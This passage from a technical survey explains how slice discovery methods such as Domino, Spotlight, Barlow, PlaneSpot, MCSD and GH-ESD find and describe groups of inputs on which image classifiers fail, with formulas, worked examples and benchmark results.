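where $x$ is the example's activations, $y$ its true label written as a vector of zeros and a one, and $p$ the predicted probabilities. The second factor, $x^{\top}x'$, is large when the activations are similar. The first depends on the errors. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence has $y-p=(0.9,-0.9)$ or the reverse. Two such mistakes in the same direction give 1.62, and two in opposite directions give −1.62. A mistake paired with a correct prediction made with 95% confidence gives at most 0.09. InfEmbed therefore tends to group errors of the same type without needing a separate setting for this, as Domino does.

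InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons on Domino's own benchmark, but it requires much more access. The user needs the classifier's parameters and, to trace an error to its source, the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a standard classifier that was 69% accurate. They split the test images repeatedly until they found groups of at least 25 with accuracy of 40% or less. This produced 25 slices, containing 954 images in total, on which the classifier was 34.9% accurate. In one slice, the classifier mostly mistook sidewinders for horned vipers. Another consisted mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The images that most increased the loss on that slice all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. The slice is therefore coherent by InfEmbed's definition, but hardly by the usual one,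 because a person would be unlikely to see vine snakes and clocks as one concept.

Wang and colleagues call these harmful images the slice's opponents and treat them as the root cause of its errors. On ImageNet, though, they searched for opponents among the test images, arguing that this is an acceptable approximation because the test and training images come from the same distribution. But the classifier never trained on those test images, so the study suggests a cause without tracing the errors to actual training examples.

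They did search the training data in their study of bone age, in which a classifier sorted X-rays into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group and left the test images unchanged. In all three versions, the worst slice InfEmbed found consisted of mid-puberty cases, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the added signal.

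This is weaker evidence than it seems. Every mid-puberty training image had the signal, so the opponents would look the same whether InfEmbed had identified the signal or just the age group. The failing group was also one of the labelled classes, so checking accuracy by class would have found it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a user still has to work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors.

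### How many dimensions to keep

Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and many methods reduce that number before clustering, partly because clusters are easier to fit in fewer dimensions. Describing the spread and tilt of one bell-shaped cluster takes three numbers in two dimensions, but 131,328 in 512.

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Domino uses it to reduce large embeddings to 128 dimensions, mainly for speed. PCA preserves large distances well, but it can merge a small group with the rest of the data if they differ along a direction with little variation. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours instead. George uses UMAP, usually with one or two dimensions, because Sohoni and colleagues found that it improved their clusters. VISLIX uses UMAP with ten dimensions.

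In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring a group's compactness by its members' nearest neighbours. They expect high-dimensional data to lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, so straight-line distances between points can be misleading. In CLIP embeddings of CelebA, blond men had a higher variance (39.6) than blond people in general (36.2), although blond men are the narrower group. When Yu and colleagues instead counted how many of each member's nearest neighbours were also in the group, narrower groups always came out as more compact. This test assumes that a narrower group should be more coherent, which may not be true of every group. They also found that t-SNE and UMAP produced clearer clusters than PCA, but t-SNE and UMAP can create gaps that the original data lack.

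PlaneSpot reduces the classifier's activations to just two dimensions before it clusters them. It uses scvis, an algorithm that biologists developed to identify cell types, which can also form small groups in high-dimensional data. Scvis combines t-SNE's objective with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Plumb and colleagues tested alternatives and measured the discovery rate for each:

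| Reduction | Dimensions | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 | not tested |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 | not tested |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 | not tested |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| PCA | 2 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

Scvis and t-SNE performed about equally, and Plumb and colleagues chose scvis because it is faster on large datasets. PCA did worse on both synthetic images and photographs. The drop in performance beyond four dimensions supports reducing the representation to very few dimensions, but the synthetic images varied in only six to eight basic features. Photographs vary in many more, and Plumb and colleagues compared the methods on them only in two dimensions.

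Using two dimensions also lets a person look at the result. Plumb and colleagues mapped the training images for classes with failures known from earlier work, coloured the maps by the classifier's confidence, and could see most of those failures. Blond men stood out clearly on a map of a classifier's own activations, although George had failed to isolate them using the same kind of representation.

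One map also suggested that an ImageNet classifier had trouble recognising tench, a kind of fish, in underwater photographs. This corrected earlier work, which had suggested that the classifier relied on the hands holding the fish. Plumb and colleagues checked this on new web images, 40 for each setting. The classifier recognised all 40 tench in people's hands, 39 in nets and 35 underwater.

The maps did not show every known failure as a single cluster. One, on tiger cats not shown in close-up, did not appear at all. Another, on frisbees without dogs or people, appeared as scattered outliers, which a clustering algorithm would probably miss. Some failures were split across several areas. Images of ties without people, for example, included a distinct group of cats wearing ties.

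Plumb and colleagues also used the maps to check whether the representation caused PlaneSpot to merge several planted slices into one group. They examined the ten synthetic test cases where this happened most. In eight, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye on the map, so the merging came from the clustering step rather than the representation.

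## Grouping errors by clustering and mixture models

Once every input has an embedding, a slice discovery method still has to decide which inputs belong together. K-means, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used on the collapsed-lung images, places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves the centres to reduce

$$\sum_i \lVert z_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2 ,$$

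where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. Neither the labels nor the predictions appear in this sum, so the clusters come out the same wherever the errors lie. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 60% of one group of 200 images and on 5% of 800 similar images nearby. If k-means puts all 1,000 in one cluster, that cluster has an error rate of 16%, which gives little hint of the failing group inside it.

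d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, measured this weakness with a Gaussian mixture model. A mixture model treats each example as drawn from one of several distributions, here bell-shaped ones, and it ignores errors just as k-means does. They compared its clusters with the regions found by their own method, which uses the classifier's loss. On face photographs, ImageNet and film ratings, their first region had a higher average loss than any of the clusters. On Amazon reviews two clusters had a higher loss, but they contained fewer reviews. Plain clustering tended to split high-loss regions among several clusters.

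Eyuboglu and colleagues found that clustering often fails even when each example's loss is added to its embedding as one more coordinate, probably because the other coordinates contribute far more to the distances between points. If an embedding has 128 dimensions with a variance of 1 along each, the squared distance between two random points averages 256, and a loss coordinate with the same variance adds only 2.

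### Training a second model to predict the errors

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) trained a second model, the auditor, to predict where the classifier goes wrong, and used no clustering. Their main aim was to repair classifiers, but the auditor's output also indicates groups on which the classifier fails.

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's probability that input $x$ is positive, and let $y(x)$ be the true label, 0 or 1. The classifier is multiaccurate for a class of functions $\mathcal{C}$ if every function $c$ in the class satisfies

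$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big]\le\alpha .$$

Each $c$ gives every input a score between −1 and 1. If $c$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the left side is the group's share of the data times the classifier's average overestimate there. For a group with 5% of the data and an average overestimate of 0.4, the left side is 0.02. A $c$ that is −1 inside the group and 0 outside it detects underestimates.

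Overestimates and underestimates in the same group can cancel out. Kim and colleagues also audit predicted positives and predicted negatives separately, since false positives and false negatives may have different causes. Separate audits reduce this cancellation because every mistake among the predicted negatives is an underestimate.

For images, the auditor is a linear regression on the embedding, with a penalty on large coefficients. It learns to predict

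$$\frac{1}{1-f(x)-y(x)},$$

which is large in magnitude where the classifier is confidently wrong. For a positive example it is −1.1 if the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, and −10 if the classifier gives 0.1. The algorithm then uses the auditor's scores $h(x)$ to correct the predictions, setting $f_{t+1}(x)\propto e^{-\eta h(x)}f_t(x)$ with a step size $\eta$, and audits the corrected predictions. Since each round removes some of the errors already found, later rounds can turn up other groups.

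Kim and colleagues tried this on a gender classifier with the "Gender Shades" photographs. The classifier was wrong on 39.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. They trained the auditor on 855 photographs without skin-type labels. In the first round, the three test images with the highest scores were all women, both black and white. In the second, they were all dark-skinned women. Three images are weak evidence of what an auditor has found, but the repair also worked, lowering the error rate for darker-skinned women to 12.5% after five rounds. The rate was 13.6% or 17.0% when the auditor used the classifier's own layers instead of an autoencoder's embedding.

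The theory's guarantee is weaker for rare groups. If some function in $\mathcal{C}$ matches the labels perfectly on a group with a share $\gamma$ of the data, the classifier's error rate on that group is at most $2\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, this bound is 10% for a group making up a fifth of the data, but an uninformative 100% for a group making up a fiftieth.

A linear auditor also has trouble with the shape of many slices. Its score keeps rising in one direction, so it can select one side of the embedding space but not a group of errors surrounded by correct predictions.

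### A movable spotlight

Spotlight, the method that d'Eon and colleagues developed, looks for such a pocket. It places a sphere in the embedding space and gives each example a weight

$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the centre and $\tau$ controls the size. The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway to the edge and 0 outside. Spotlight then adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ to solve

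$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\sum_i\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i k_i\ge S ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the classifier's loss on example $i$. The first expression is the average loss under the spotlight. Without the minimum weight $S$, the best solution would usually be a tiny sphere around the single worst example.

Spotlight begins its search with a sphere that covers the whole dataset. A penalty on small total weights keeps the sphere large at first, then gradually relaxes so that the sphere can shrink towards a region of high loss. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered from $\ell_i$ to $(1-k_i/\max_j k_j)\,\ell_i$, where $k_i$ is the weight of example $i$, and searches again.

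On a classifier that predicted gender from faces, the first three spotlights consisted of profile views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces. On a sentiment classifier trained only on English, the first spotlight picked out Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently judged negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have shown this, because almost all of the highest-loss reviews were mislabelled, such as one that called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars. On chest X-rays, Spotlight had no advantage over sorting by loss. It found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to notice among the highest-loss images.

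Spotlight can collect examples from several classes, such as various tools that an ImageNet classifier confuses with each other. But Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish false positives from false negatives, because it uses only the loss. It also uses the same width in every direction, so it fits long, thin slices poorly.

### Splitting on one feature at a time

Barlow is based on fault tree analysis, from safety engineering. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, used Barlow to produce failure rules short enough for an engineer to read. It first takes all images with one true label, to study missed cases, or with one predicted label, to study false alarms. From the features of an adversarially robust network, it keeps the 20 that carry the most information about whether the classifier is right.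 It then grows a decision tree on these features to predict the classifier's failures. Each branch compares one feature with a threshold, and each leaf is a candidate slice.

A leaf matters more if its error rate is high and if it accounts for many of the errors. Barlow therefore ranks leaves by the product

$$IV(C)=ER(C)\times EC(C),$$

where $ER$ is the error rate in the leaf and $EC$ is the fraction of all the errors that fall in it.

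In one example, an ImageNet classifier misclassified about 401 of 1,300 purse images (30.85%). Barlow split the images at a value of 0.3641 on feature 1456. The leaf below that value had about 615 images and 257 errors, an error rate of 41.8%, and the leaf above it had about 685 images and 144 errors, a rate of 21.0%. A leaf's importance is its error rate multiplied by its share of all the errors, which gives 0.418 × 0.641 = 0.27 for the lower leaf and 0.08 for the upper one. The images that most activated feature 1456 showed buckles, and a random sample of failures from the lower leaf had none.

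Singla and colleagues ran this analysis on training images because ImageNet has about 1,300 of them per class and only 50 validation images. This makes the leaves larger, but a network usually fits its training data so well that its remaining mistakes are, according to Yu and colleagues, much less informative about how it will perform on new inputs.

Singla and colleagues limit Barlow's tree to three levels to keep its rules readable, since people can keep only a few conditions in mind. In tests with planted slices, Plumb and colleagues found that trees of this depth recovered 7% of the slices. Trees with eleven levels recovered 48%, but their rules can involve eleven conditions on unnamed features.

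### Domino's mixture model

Domino returns to clustering but uses the classifier's errors to help form the clusters. It represents each example by an embedding $z_i$, a true label $y_i$ and a prediction $\hat y_i$, and assumes that each example comes from one of several hidden clusters. Cluster $j$ has probability $\pi_j$. Within it, embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}$ with centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$, the label is class $c$ with probability $p_{j,c}$, and the prediction is class $c$ with probability $\hat p_{j,c}$.

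The model also assumes that, within a cluster, the three observations are independent. Their probabilities therefore multiply, and adding over the clusters gives the probability of one example:

$$P(z_i,y_i,\hat y_i)=\sum_j \pi_j\;\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_{j,y_i}\;\hat p_{j,\hat y_i}.$$

The logarithm of this, added over all examples, is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the clusters fit the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues add an exponent $\gamma$ to the label and prediction terms:

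$$\sum_i\log\sum_j \pi_j\;\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;\big(p_{j,y_i}\,\hat p_{j,\hat y_i}\big)^{\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, this is an ordinary Gaussian mixture that ignores errors. Larger values give more weight to labels and predictions but may make the slices less coherent. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10.

An example shows why $\gamma=1$ may be too low. Suppose a classifier misses half the cases in a cluster of collapsed lungs, and the missed and detected cases have the same distribution of embeddings. Every label is positive, and each prediction has probability 0.5. If the mixture model splits the cluster by prediction, each prediction's probability rises to 1, but each new cluster has half the original $\pi_j$. At $\gamma=1$ these changes cancel exactly, so separating the errors doesn't improve the model's fit. At $\gamma=10$ the prediction term in the original cluster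 is $0.5^{10}$, or 1/1,024, and splitting makes each example's overall term in the likelihood 512 times larger.

Domino fits the clusters by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates how strongly each example belongs to each cluster:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,(p_{j,y_i}\hat p_{j,\hat y_i})^{\gamma}}{\sum_l \pi_l\,\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,(p_{l,y_i}\hat p_{l,\hat y_i})^{\gamma}} .$$

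The maximisation step treats these memberships as weights and recalculates the clusters. For instance,

$$\pi_j=\frac1n\sum_i r_{ij},\qquad \mu_j=\frac{\sum_i r_{ij}z_i}{\sum_i r_{ij}},\qquad \hat p_{j,c}=\frac{\sum_i r_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=c]}{\sum_i r_{ij}} ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=c]$ is 1 if the prediction is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The new clusters give new memberships, and so on until the fit stops improving.

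Take a false negative that lies equally close to two clusters of the same size and spread. The clusters agree on the probability of its label. In the first, which consists mostly of missed cases, a negative prediction has probability 0.8, and in the second it has probability 0.1. Everything else cancels, which leaves

$$r_1=\frac{0.8^{\gamma}}{0.8^{\gamma}+0.1^{\gamma}} .$$

Membership in the first cluster is 0.50 at $\gamma=0$, about 0.89 at $\gamma=1$ and nearly 1 at $\gamma=10$, where the odds are about a billion to one. For the embedding to outweigh the prediction, the example must be much closer to the second cluster's centre than to the first's. The difference in squared distance, in units of the clusters' variance, must exceed 4 at $\gamma=1$ and 42 at $\gamma=10$.

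A round of expectation-maximisation never makes the fit worse, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best one, so the starting point matters. Eyuboglu and colleagues first started from k-means clusters and got slices that mixed errors with correct predictions. They now start from the confusion matrix, the table that counts examples by true and predicted label. With two classes, the table has four cells, and Domino assigns at least six of its 25 starting clusters to each. It also adds a little random noise so that clusters from the same cell can diverge.

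Since the model describes all the data, most of the 25 clusters may contain mainly correct predictions. Domino therefore returns the clusters with the largest gap between labels and predictions, $\sum_c|\hat p_{j,c}-p_{j,c}|$. A cluster in which 95% of the labels but only 20% of the predictions are positive scores 1.5 out of a possible 2. But a cluster made up equally of false positives and false negatives would score 0, even though every prediction in it was wrong. Starting the clusters from the confusion matrix and setting $\gamma$ high make such a cluster unlikely.

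When every method used the same embedding, Domino's mixture model was about twice as precise as the next-best grouping step on rare and noisy slices of natural images. However, a baseline that returned the cells of the confusion matrix did better on slices caused by a spurious correlation. If a classifier relies heavily on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will be ones without a drain, so the list of false negatives is close to the slice.

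### Clustering in three dimensions

PlaneSpot returns to the idea of adding the errors as an extra coordinate, but it first reduces the embedding to two dimensions, so there is much less to drown them out. Plumb and colleagues run it on the images of one class at a time. They rescale the two map coordinates to lie between 0 and 1 and add the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight $w$. Each image becomes a point

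$$\big(s_1,\;s_2,\;w\cdot h\big),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its map coordinates and $h$ is the confidence. An ordinary Gaussian mixture model then clusters these points.

The confidence coordinate makes a large difference. In tuning runs on 20 synthetic test cases, PlaneSpot recovered 57% of the planted slices using the map alone ($w = 0$) and 95% with $w = 0.025$. The map alone may do less well on other slices, because those planted with wrong labels are probably unusually easy to find in a classifier's own activations.

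PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln\hat L ,$$

where $m$ is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, $n$ is the number of images and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the fitted model. A lower value is better. More clusters always allow a closer fit, and the first term charges for them. If clusters can take any width and tilt, each new one in three dimensions adds ten quantities: three for its centre, six for its shape and one for its size. With 1,000 images, a new cluster must then raise the log-likelihood by about 35 to be worth adding. A group of 100 images can do this with an average gain of 0.35 each, but a group of ten needs 3.5 each. The criterion therefore tends to leave small groups inside larger clusters unless they stand out sharply.

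Finally, PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors. A cluster with 50 errors in 200 images scores 12.5, one with 20 errors in 40 images scores 10, and one with five errors in five images scores 5. Barlow's importance value is the same product divided by a constant for any one set of images, so it ranks the clusters in the same order.

### Building a slice from nearest neighbours

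Domino and PlaneSpot assume that a slice is roughly an ellipse in the embedding space, and Spotlight assumes a sphere. In 2025, Yu and colleagues dropped the assumption about shape. Their method, MCSD, first links each example to its ten nearest neighbours, setting $q_{ij}=1$ if example $j$ is among the neighbours of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. It then gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

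$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n .$$

The first term rewards high loss, and the second rewards links between members of the slice. The slice can contain at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. A chain or a crescent of linked examples can score as well as a round cluster.

The setting $\lambda$ determines how much loss the method will give up for coherence. An isolated mistake for which the classifier gave the correct label a 5% probability adds its loss of 3.0 to the objective. An example at 50% has a loss of only 0.7, but if it has four members of the slice among its neighbours and is a neighbour of all four, it adds $0.7+8\lambda$. The method therefore favours the connected example at $\lambda=1$, where it adds 8.7, but favours the isolated mistake at $\lambda=0.25$, where the connected example adds only 2.7.

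MCSD also needs only a loss for each example, so it works on tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to an object detector for driving scenes, and the images they sampled from MCSD's slices for pedestrians and traffic lights were all taken at night. A sample of the highest-loss images showed no such pattern. For a classifier of blond hair, the faces they sampled from MCSD's slice were all men, whereas Domino's slice was more mixed.

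MCSD was more precise than Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot on all three kinds of planted slice in the public part of Domino's benchmark. Its slices were also the most compact, but this is weaker evidence because MCSD optimises partly for compactness. It finds one slice at a time and must remove it before searching for another. On 3,056 faces it took 39 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Domino.

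### Where the grouping goes wrong

Plumb and colleagues examined why four of the methods missed planted slices in their synthetic images by tracing what happened to each missed slice's members. A group is merged if it consists mostly of images from planted slices but mixes two or more slices, and impure if more than a fifth of its images belong to no planted slice.

| Method | Not returned | Correctly isolated | In a merged group | In an impure group |
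|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |

Merging accounts for at least a third of the members in every row. PlaneSpot missed the fewest slices, so its figures are based on the fewest cases, but the slices it merged were usually easy to tell apart on its own map.

One explanation is how these methods use errors. Suppose a classifier misses collapsed lungs without drains and also misses small collapsed lungs. Both groups have the same label and the same wrong prediction, so Domino's label and prediction terms cannot separate them, however large $\gamma$ is. PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate is low for both groups, so both methods can only separate them by their embeddings.

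Spotlight was the only method to leave out many of the images it should have returned. Plumb and colleagues suggest that methods should instead divide up the whole space, including regions where the classifier does well, as Domino and PlaneSpot do. This makes the number of clusters more important. If there are too few, separate failures share a cluster, and if there are too many, a user has to recognise that several clusters show the same failure. Domino uses 25 clusters by default, regardless of the data. PlaneSpot chooses the number based on how well the clusters describe where the points lie, which need not match the number of ways the classifier fails.

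Real slices can also be small or lack a clear boundary. When Plumb and colleagues mapped photographs of baseball gloves, black-and-white team pictures formed a small, low-confidence cluster that a decision tree or linear model could easily overlook. In another slice, the classifier was less confident about gloves worn away from a baseball field, but its confidence fell gradually towards that region. The photographs just outside the region were also hard to classify, though nearly all were taken on baseball fields. Any boundary there would either cut off part of the slice or include images that do not fit its description.

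All of these methods have settings that affect what they find. Plumb and colleagues tuned the main one for each method on 20 synthetic test cases:

| Method | Setting | Discovery rate at each value |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Depth of tree | 0.07 at 3; 0.36 at 7; 0.48 at 11 |
| Spotlight | Minimum weight (share of data) | 0.49 at 0.005; 0.88 at 0.01; 0.88 at 0.02; 0.48 at 0.04 |
| Domino | $\gamma$ | 0.48 at 5; 0.72 at 10; 0.70 at 15; 0.60 at 20 |
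| PlaneSpot | $w$ | 0.57 at 0; 0.95 at 0.025; 0.88 at 0.05; 0.87 at 0.1 |

Doubling Spotlight's minimum weight from 0.02 to 0.04 nearly halved its discovery rate. The two settings that tied at 0.88 differed in how well they found broader and narrower slices, so a classifier with failures of several sizes may have no single best setting.

This tuning was possible only because the researchers had planted the slices and could count how many each setting recovered, which a user with a real classifier cannot do. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does not underperform on them. d'Eon and colleagues chose spotlights covering 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, after finding that much smaller ones showed no common theme and much larger ones were too broad. Both approaches depend on someone inspecting the results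 and judging whether they make sense.

Yu and colleagues automated part of this judgement. They find a slice on half of the validation data, apply it to the other half, and choose the $\lambda$ that gives the most compact slice on which accuracy is at least 15 percentage points below average. This method needs no known slices, but Yu and colleagues still set the size of the slice from experience. On blond faces, accuracy inside the slice rose from 19% to 57% as the permitted size went from 1% to 20% of the data. The method measures compactness in the same embedding that produced the slice, so it cannot detect when the embedding omits the feature behind the errors.

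## Describing a discovered slice in words

A method that groups images by their embeddings returns a list of images. A person looking through the list may notice that nearly all the images show blond men, or may find nothing in common among them. Without a description, the developer can't tell whether the failure matters for the product, and nobody can check the result on new images.

To describe the group in words is to make a claim about every image that fits the description. As with the photographs of zebras and people, that claim can be false even if the classifier got every image in the group wrong.

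Yu and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method, MCSD, returns only examples, so they had to describe its slices themselves. They tested it on a classifier that caught 61% of all toxic comments but only 25% of those in MCSD's slice. To help describe the slice, they gave ChatGPT ten of its comments and ten from toxic comments in general, and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT answered that the slice contained detailed historical and ethical discussions that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. Yu and colleagues then read the slice's comments and agreed that most were positive about minority groups. They concluded that the classifier tends to classify such comments as non-toxic, even when they are toxic. Their reading supports the description of the slice, but confirming the conclusion would require testing the classifier on other toxic comments of the same kind.

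### Choosing a phrase for a finished group

Domino was the first slice discovery method to produce its own descriptions, using the space that images and phrases share in CLIP. It averages the vectors of the images in the slice, giving more weight to those that belong to it more strongly. It then subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class and returns the phrase whose vector has the largest dot product with the result:

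$$\arg\max_j\; t_j^{\top}\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\big),$$

where $t_j$ is the vector of phrase $j$.

The subtraction removes whatever the slice shares with the rest of its class. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, one for cars and one for snow. The images in a slice average (0.9, 0.6), and all car images average (0.9, 0.1). The phrase "a photo of a car" is at (1, 0), and "a photo of snow" is at (0, 1). Without the subtraction, the car phrase would score 0.9 and the snow phrase 0.6. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.5), so the car phrase scores 0 and the snow phrase 0.5.

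Domino takes its descriptions from a list of phrases that the user prepares beforehand. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues completed the phrase "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For CelebA's portraits, they wrote thirty templates with blanks, used a language model to fill them in to make 100,000 phrases, and kept the 10,000 that the model scored as most plausible. For medical data, they used physicians' reports, 159,830 texts for chest X-rays and 41,258 for EEGs. In three EEG examples, a seizure detector did badly on young patients, and Domino picked out reports that mentioned a young age.

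For natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often Domino ranked the planted slice's name, or a synonym, highly:

| Cause of the failure | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

This is far better than chance, since the list contained thousands of phrases, but the top phrase was wrong around 60% of the time. Domino always returns the phrase with the largest dot product, even when nothing in the list describes the failure. The planted slices were also fairly easy to name, because Eyuboglu and colleagues built them from ImageNet categories and CelebA attributes, which already have short names. Plumb and colleagues found failures that are harder to name, such as "baseball gloves worn away from a baseball field", which no single word describes.

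Domino's formula also compares the slice with its whole class, so the phrase describes what is unusual about the slice, which may not be what causes the errors. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, instead look for words that distinguish a classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. For each class, they train a linear model on CLIP embeddings to predict whether the classifier gets an image right. The direction perpendicular to this model's boundary, which they call the failure direction, runs from easy images to hard ones.

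They then compare a plain reference caption, such as "a photo of a person", with more specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". A caption's score depends on how closely the change in meaning follows the failure direction:

$$\text{score}(c)=w^{\top}\,\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}.$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the vectors of the reference caption and the specific caption, and $w$ is the failure direction, which points towards the hard images.

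To test the captions, Jain and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. They removed most of one subclass from the training data of each broad class, for instance beavers from the aquatic mammals. The reduced subclass's caption ranked first for 80% of the classes and in the top two for 95%. The list for each class contained only its five subclasses, so guessing would have scored 20% and 40%, which makes the result less impressive than it looks next to Domino's much lower one.

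Jain and colleagues also captioned failures that nobody had planted. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one hard caption described white cats on grass. To check their captions, they found the test images closest to each one in CLIP's embedding space. The classifier was less accurate on images near the hard captions than on those near the easy ones. This tests the description itself and not just the original group, although they used the same embedding to choose each caption and to decide which images matched it.

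A caption that passes such a check can still describe the wrong feature. For tench, the method pointed to whether a person was holding the fish, but new photographs that Plumb and colleagues collected suggested the problem was underwater settings.

Jain and colleagues also found a way to work without a caption list, using image generators that can turn a CLIP vector into a picture. Rotating the vector for "a photo of a cat" towards the failure direction makes the generator produce white cats on grass. A picture can reveal a failure that no caption on the list describes, as long as CLIP represents the relevant feature, but a person still has to put it into words.

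The method also finds only the most prominent failure in each class, because it uses one failure direction per class. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) is designed to separate several failures within a class. It looks for cases where a spurious correlation doesn't hold, such as aeroplanes on the ground when most aeroplanes in the training data are in the sky. An ordinary classifier learns about both aeroplanes and sky, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. FACTS therefore trains a new model on the same data with a heavy penalty on large weights, which pushes the model to rely on the easier cue, the sky.

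FACTS tries several penalties and keeps the model whose probabilities for the correct label vary most within each class. Suppose 95% of the aeroplanes are in the sky, and two models give these a probability of 0.95. If the first model gives the other aeroplanes 0.6, its variance is 0.006. If the second gives them 0.1, its variance is 0.034, so FACTS chooses the second. A mixture model then groups each class's images by their CLIP embeddings and the chosen model's outputs. Users can optionally name the groups with a captioning model or by matching phrases as Domino does.

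These slices come from a deliberately biased model, so the original classifier may do well on them. Yenamandra and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a large classifier may have memorised rare cases without learning to generalise from them. But a name for such a slice describes a bias in the data, and the user still has to check whether the original classifier fails on that slice.

Bias-to-Text (2024), as Konforti and colleagues describe it, captions each image and extracts keywords from the captions. It then favours keywords that CLIP scores as similar to a class's misclassified images but not to its correctly classified ones. It can therefore return a word that nobody thought to list, but only if the word appears in a caption. A captioning model trained on everyday photographs would probably not mention a chest drain.

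### Naming attributes before the search

HiBug (2023) and HiBug2 (2025) work in the opposite order. They first tag the images with attributes, then look for combinations of tags on which the model does badly. Tools such as SliceLine search recorded attributes in a similar way, but here AI models supply the attributes. The tags that define a slice also describe it. These methods cannot find a failure that no combination of tags can express.

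The search can also return far too many slices. According to Konforti and colleagues, HiBug2 examines combinations of up to three attributes and keeps those on which accuracy is below average. This filter is weak because chance would put roughly half of the groups below average even if the model failed equally often on all of them. *GH-ESD* (December 2025) tested HiBug2 on 21 kinds of object-detection failure that three computer-vision researchers had defined. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, of which 2,770 combined three attributes. A language model judge matched only 36% of the slices to one of the 21 kinds of failure, and the matched slices covered 71% of those kinds.

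Relations are also hard to express with tags. One of the failures was "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" fit that scene, but they also fit a bicycle hiding a person. Another failure involved dumpsters that look like trucks, and a list of tags cannot easily express that resemblance.

GH-ESD therefore starts from whole sentences, which it treats as hypotheses. Some come from a language model that reads a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". Others come from the data: a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, captions a sample of image regions, and a language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then judges whether each object fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD converts the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no" into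 a number between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

If "yes" leads by 2, for example, $c$ is 0.88.

GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as objects match it more strongly. It takes the objects with $c$ above 0.5, sorts them by $c$, and fits a line to the errors in a window that slides along the list. The steepest slope must exceed 0.2, so the error rate must rise by more than two percentage points when $c$ rises by 0.1. This test rejected "very distant cars", a plausible hypothesis, because the errors showed no consistent trend.

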